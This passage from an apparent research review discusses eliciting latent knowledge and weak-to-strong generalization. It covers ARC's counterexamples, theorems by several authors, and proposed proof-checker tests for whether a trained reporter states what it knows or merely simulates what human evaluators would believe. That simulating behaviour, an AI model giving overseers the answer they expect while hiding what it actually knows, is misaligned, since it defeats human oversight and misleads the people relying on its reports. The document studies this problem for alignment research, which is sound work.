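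A score of zero on those questions wouldn't prove simulation alone, because a model that didn't know the answers would probably fall back on popular belief too. Researchers would also need evidence that the model knows the answers, such as a correct prediction it could hardly have made without knowing them. Mathematics might supply a few cases. For example, the model might be able to find a counterexample, checkable by computer, to a conjecture that most experts believe. If the same model, trained without labels, still called the conjecture true, it would be reporting the experts' opinion and not its own knowledge.

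## Can average-case results bear on the worst case, and which would count as progress?

No average-case result can meet ELK's worst-case standard, because it averages only over models that researchers have already trained. Experiments can still make a particular counterexample more or less believable, and counterexamples can help researchers decide what to measure.

### Why a success today is weak evidence

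Suppose researchers train 300 reporters with the same method and find that all of them are honest. If the next reporter came from the same population, the researchers could be 95% confident that its chance of being dishonest was below 1%. But a future predictor will probably be larger, and it may think in ways that no current model does, so the 300 successes don't show that its reporter would be honest. Christiano and colleagues also accept even unlikely counterexamples, so a single one is enough to reject a method, however many times it has succeeded.

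People who want good odds rather than a guarantee have a different reason for caution. Even if the breaker's story is true, a method would often succeed on today's models. If students become human simulators only once they can model people very well, the method can appear to work until then.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a method has even odds of working on superhuman models. If it would work there, it has a 95% chance of passing a test on today's models. If it would fail there, it still has an 80% chance of passing, because today's test is easier. Then

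$$P(\text{works later} \mid \text{passes now}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

$$P(\text{works later} \mid \text{fails now}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = 0.20$$

Passing raises the probability only from 50% to 54%, while failing lowers it to 20%. Failure in an easy setting is therefore much stronger evidence than success.

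This holds only if the test is easier than ELK, but weak-to-strong experiments are easier in some ways and harder in others. Labels that are wrong 40% of the time are harder to learn from than the error-free labels in ELK's baseline, so a student's copying them is only weak evidence against the baseline. The reward models that preferred answers containing human misconceptions are more worrying, because nobody had planted errors in their training labels.

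### Premises that experiments can test

The builder in ARC's game may reply that a scenario is implausible, and most of ARC's scenarios need premises that researchers could investigate. One is that simulating a person can take less computation than translating a large predictor. This implies that translation should take more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person should take about the same amount.

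Researchers could take questions that people get wrong but the predictor gets right, train one reporter to translate using the true answers and another to simulate people using their answers, and count the labels each needs. Suppose translation needs 200 labels for a predictor with a billion parameters and this number doubles whenever the predictor grows tenfold, while simulation always needs 5,000. Translation would then need fewer labels until the predictor was about 44,000 times larger, so every experiment on models with up to a trillion parameters would favour the truthful reporter. Researchers could see the two label counts converging if they plotted them against predictor size, but not from the truthful reporter's average score.

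Other counterexamples suggest measurements in the same way:

| ARC's counterexample | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| The reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can tell that people will think so | Accuracy when people's belief is settled before the diamond's fate is |
| The reporter reasons as well as possible with human concepts | Accuracy on mistakes that even the best-informed people make |
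| The predictor has no variable for "diamond" | How complex a reporter must be to find familiar concepts as predictors grow |

Friedl and colleagues formally state another premise in their impossibility theorem, which applies to training that does not select among "robustly capable" agents. These agents do as well as possible on the training objective however conditions change. Such training may produce an agent that predicts its evaluator's verdicts, even if every verdict during training was correct.

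Experiments could test whether real training is indifferent between truth and human opinion. Researchers could train 100 reporters from different random seeds, on clean labels that fit both, and count how many reporters of each kind they get. If 90 were truthful, training would clearly favour the truth in that setting, but the other ten would still give the breaker a counterexample.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, *every* robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Weak supervisors routinely make learnable mistakes, yet strong students often outperform them. This is consistent with the theorem because real students don't do as well as possible on their training objective. Both theorems assume that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so simulation can be a problem even without an ontology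 mismatch.

### What the weak-to-strong theorems guarantee

A theorem is broader than an experiment because it covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including models nobody has trained. But most weak-to-strong theorems still concern average error over inputs, and the breaker can reject their assumptions. These assumptions usually make the truth easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

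Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove one of the simplest results. They call the student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor's labels the misfit, and show that

$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{student's error} \geq \text{misfit}$$

where all three are mean squared differences. The theorem has four conditions:

- The student minimizes squared error on the weak labels.
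- It chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This is true if researchers train only a network's last linear layer.
- The set contains the true answers.
- The student has unlimited data and finds the best fit.

Suppose two questions both have the true answer 1, and a student has to give the same answer to both. The supervisor's labels are 3 and 1, so its mean squared error is (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2. The student fits these labels best by answering 2 both times. Its misfit to the labels is then 1 and its error is 1, so its error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. If the student also can't answer above 1.5, it answers 1.5 both times. Its misfit is then 1.25 and its error is 0.25, which is 1.75 lower than the supervisor's.

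The student's answers are the point in the convex set closest to the labels, and the truth is also in that set. The angle at the student's point between the directions to the labels and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the squared distance from the labels to the student's answers plus the squared distance from the student's answers to the truth.

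Researchers can measure misfit without true labels, so this looks like what ELK needs, a guaranteed improvement on questions nobody can check. The breaker has two good replies.

One way to eliminate the gain is to make the supervisor's error something the student can represent. If the labels are 3 and 3, the student copies them perfectly. Its misfit is 0, and its error is 4, the same as its supervisor's. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees no gain for a human simulator.

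The other is to choose a truth that the student cannot represent. Suppose the labels are still 3 and 1, but are now correct. The student still answers 2 both times and its misfit is still 1, but its error is now 1 and its supervisor's is 0. The student's gain of 1 over its supervisor has become a loss of 1, with no change in anything the researchers can observe.

Li and Cai cover both cases by adding a term to the earlier formula for a linear student's gain:

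$$\text{gain} = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - A$$

As before, $e_{\text{out}}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent. The new term, $A$, is the error the student would have if it trained on true labels. If the student can represent the truth, $A$ is zero and researchers can use unlabelled data to calculate the gain. The guarantee therefore depends on that condition, which unlabelled data can't confirm and which a breaker who imagines a predictor with alien concepts would deny.

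Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data where the best available function only approximates the truth. If that function has an error of ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε, so an error of 0.01 weakens it by some multiple of 0.1. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties, the measured gain was close to the misfit.

### Theorems about concepts the model already has

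Somerstep and colleagues are more pessimistic about training on weak labels. They treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts, including the intended one. The supervisor uses the right concept but applies it badly, and a student trained on its labels learns the flaws as well as the concept.

Their alternative is to show the strong model some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, have it write new answers to the training questions, and fine-tune it on those answers. In one experiment, the intended concept was talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in a film, the weak model answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, prompted with other weakly labelled examples, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. On a 100-question version of TruthfulQA, this method's content scores ranged from 7.1 to 7.6 out of 10 across four weak models, compared with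 2.9 to 5.3 for bootstrapping through an intermediate model.

In the theory, the weight on the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, provided the supervisor's answers are unrelated to every concept except the intended one. A breaker would add the concept "what this supervisor would say", which fits the examples better than the truth does. If the supervisor's mean squared deviation from the truth is 0.5, then 20 examples typically shift the odds towards that concept by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and more examples would shift them further.

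Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, concede more to the breaker. Their student can represent its supervisor exactly and fits every weak label, and the labels are barely more accurate than coin flips. They prove that the student can still approach perfect accuracy.

This works because the student has far more features than training labels. A few of its features vary much more than the rest, and the true answer depends on one of these. Each weak label correlates slightly with the true answer, and over many labels these correlations add up in that feature. The supervisor's errors are spread over a huge number of minor features, where they hardly affect answers to new questions.

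The number of weak labels has to be in the right range. Wu and Sahai's theorem describes a limit, but one of their settings scales roughly to a supervisor trained on 10,000 true labels and a student with 100 million features, which would need between 10,000 and 63,000 weak labels. They expect imitation to return when the labels far outnumber the features, or with fewer labels if the supervisor's mistaken idea is moderately prominent in the student's features. A small model's mistaken idea may not be that prominent, but a human supervisor's easily could be, so the breaker would attack the human case.

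In a theoretical study of small neural networks, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyze how the student finds the right feature when pretraining has narrowed it down to a space of $s$ dimensions. The student finds the feature in about $s^{3/2}$ steps of training on a weak model's outputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, however many dimensions the input has. With $s = 100$, that is about 1,000 steps. The student also keeps its other skills, while ordinary fine-tuning can make it forget features similar to the one it is learning.

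The theorem proves elicitation in a fairly literal sense, but it requires the weak model to be closely aligned with the right feature already, and under its assumptions the student can't become better aligned than its supervisor. A breaker would choose a supervisor aligned with "looks safe on camera", and the same training would presumably elicit that feature just as efficiently.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error can scale as the square of its supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. Their result is for random feature networks and a target function of one especially simple mathematical type. For more mixed targets, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. The breaker would deny that "Is the diamond in the room?"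 is such a simple target.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student can outperform its supervisor even when it is no more powerful, because it sees too few labelled inputs to reproduce the supervisor exactly. To remove this advantage, the breaker only has to supply more labels.

### Questions that a proof checker can mark

In mathematics, researchers can use a proof checker to get true answers to questions that people misjudge. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it can settle even questions that hardly anyone can judge.

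Researchers could build a test set from many obscure statements:

1. Have a strong model search for a proof or disproof of each statement, and run the results through the checker. Its verdicts become the hidden true labels.
2. Ask mathematicians to judge the statements without seeing the proofs, and set aside those on which they are confident and wrong.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on the mathematicians' answers to the other statements.
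4. Ask the trained copy about the statements set aside in step 2.

A human simulator would give the mathematicians' wrong answers, while a truthful student would agree with the checker. If a student got 200 out of 200 such statements right, researchers could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar statements was below about 1.5%.

A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because a model that can find a proof after a long search doesn't necessarily have the answer when someone asks for a quick yes or no. Researchers would have to give the student enough computation to find the proof, or show that its activations already contain the answer. They would also need statements whose proofs haven't appeared in the student's training text.

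A similar test could use computer programs. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge code from a human engineer's correct labels, and is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If researchers specify exactly what a program should do, a proof checker can often verify whether it does, and the results could serve as the hidden labels. This test is closer to the SmartVault, because people could be fooled by code that looks fine.

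Even so, these tests leave out part of ELK, because the model and the checker share a formal language and nobody has to translate between different concepts. Where a model can produce a checkable proof, people also don't need to trust its reporter. The tests would still show whether a training method can keep a model from deferring to human opinion, and that effect might carry over to questions that no checker can settle.

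### Which results would count as progress?

Researchers should decide which average-case results would count as progress before the results come in, especially now that AI agents can search for high scores so easily. Anthropic suggests that evaluating ideas, rather than generating them, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

PGR also needs a better baseline. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, the strong model before this training 70%, the student 60% and the ceiling 80%. The student's PGR is 0.5, but training on the weak labels has lowered the strong model's score by ten points. In Somerstep and colleagues' experiments on math problems, ordinary training on weak labels often lowered the strong model's score.

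With that baseline in place, results could be graded by which explanations they rule out:

- **No progress on ELK: a higher PGR on familiar tasks.** The agents run by Wen and colleagues reached 0.97 on chat preferences, but a simulator of well-informed people could do equally well. Raising the score to 0.99, or repeating it with larger models, wouldn't change this. The method could still be useful for training chatbots.

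- **Weak progress: gains that survive easily imitated errors.** The student should beat both its supervisor and the untrained strong model when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to predict. It should also repeat few of the mistakes that it could avoid. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's label in the prompt, the confidence loss reached an average PGR of only 0.046. A method that reached 0.5 there would show that gains don't have to depend on the supervisor being hard to copy. The student might still be simulating someone better informed.

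- **Strong progress: gains where human opinion is salient and wrong, under optimization, with the method fixed in advance.** Questions that even the best-informed people get wrong would rule out a simulator of those people. Optimization means actively searching for inputs that fool the reporter, since a random test set can miss rare failures. In the vault made of Python code, for instance, a search could write new programs to fool the detector, and researchers could run each program to see whether the diamond was still there. Fixing the method means choosing every setting before anyone sees the true labels. Wen and colleagues went partway when they moved two methods to math and code without changing them, but they still allowed some tuning. A method that met all these conditions could still fail on a predictor with very different concepts from ours. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues didn't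 know whether that problem made up 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty or only 5%.
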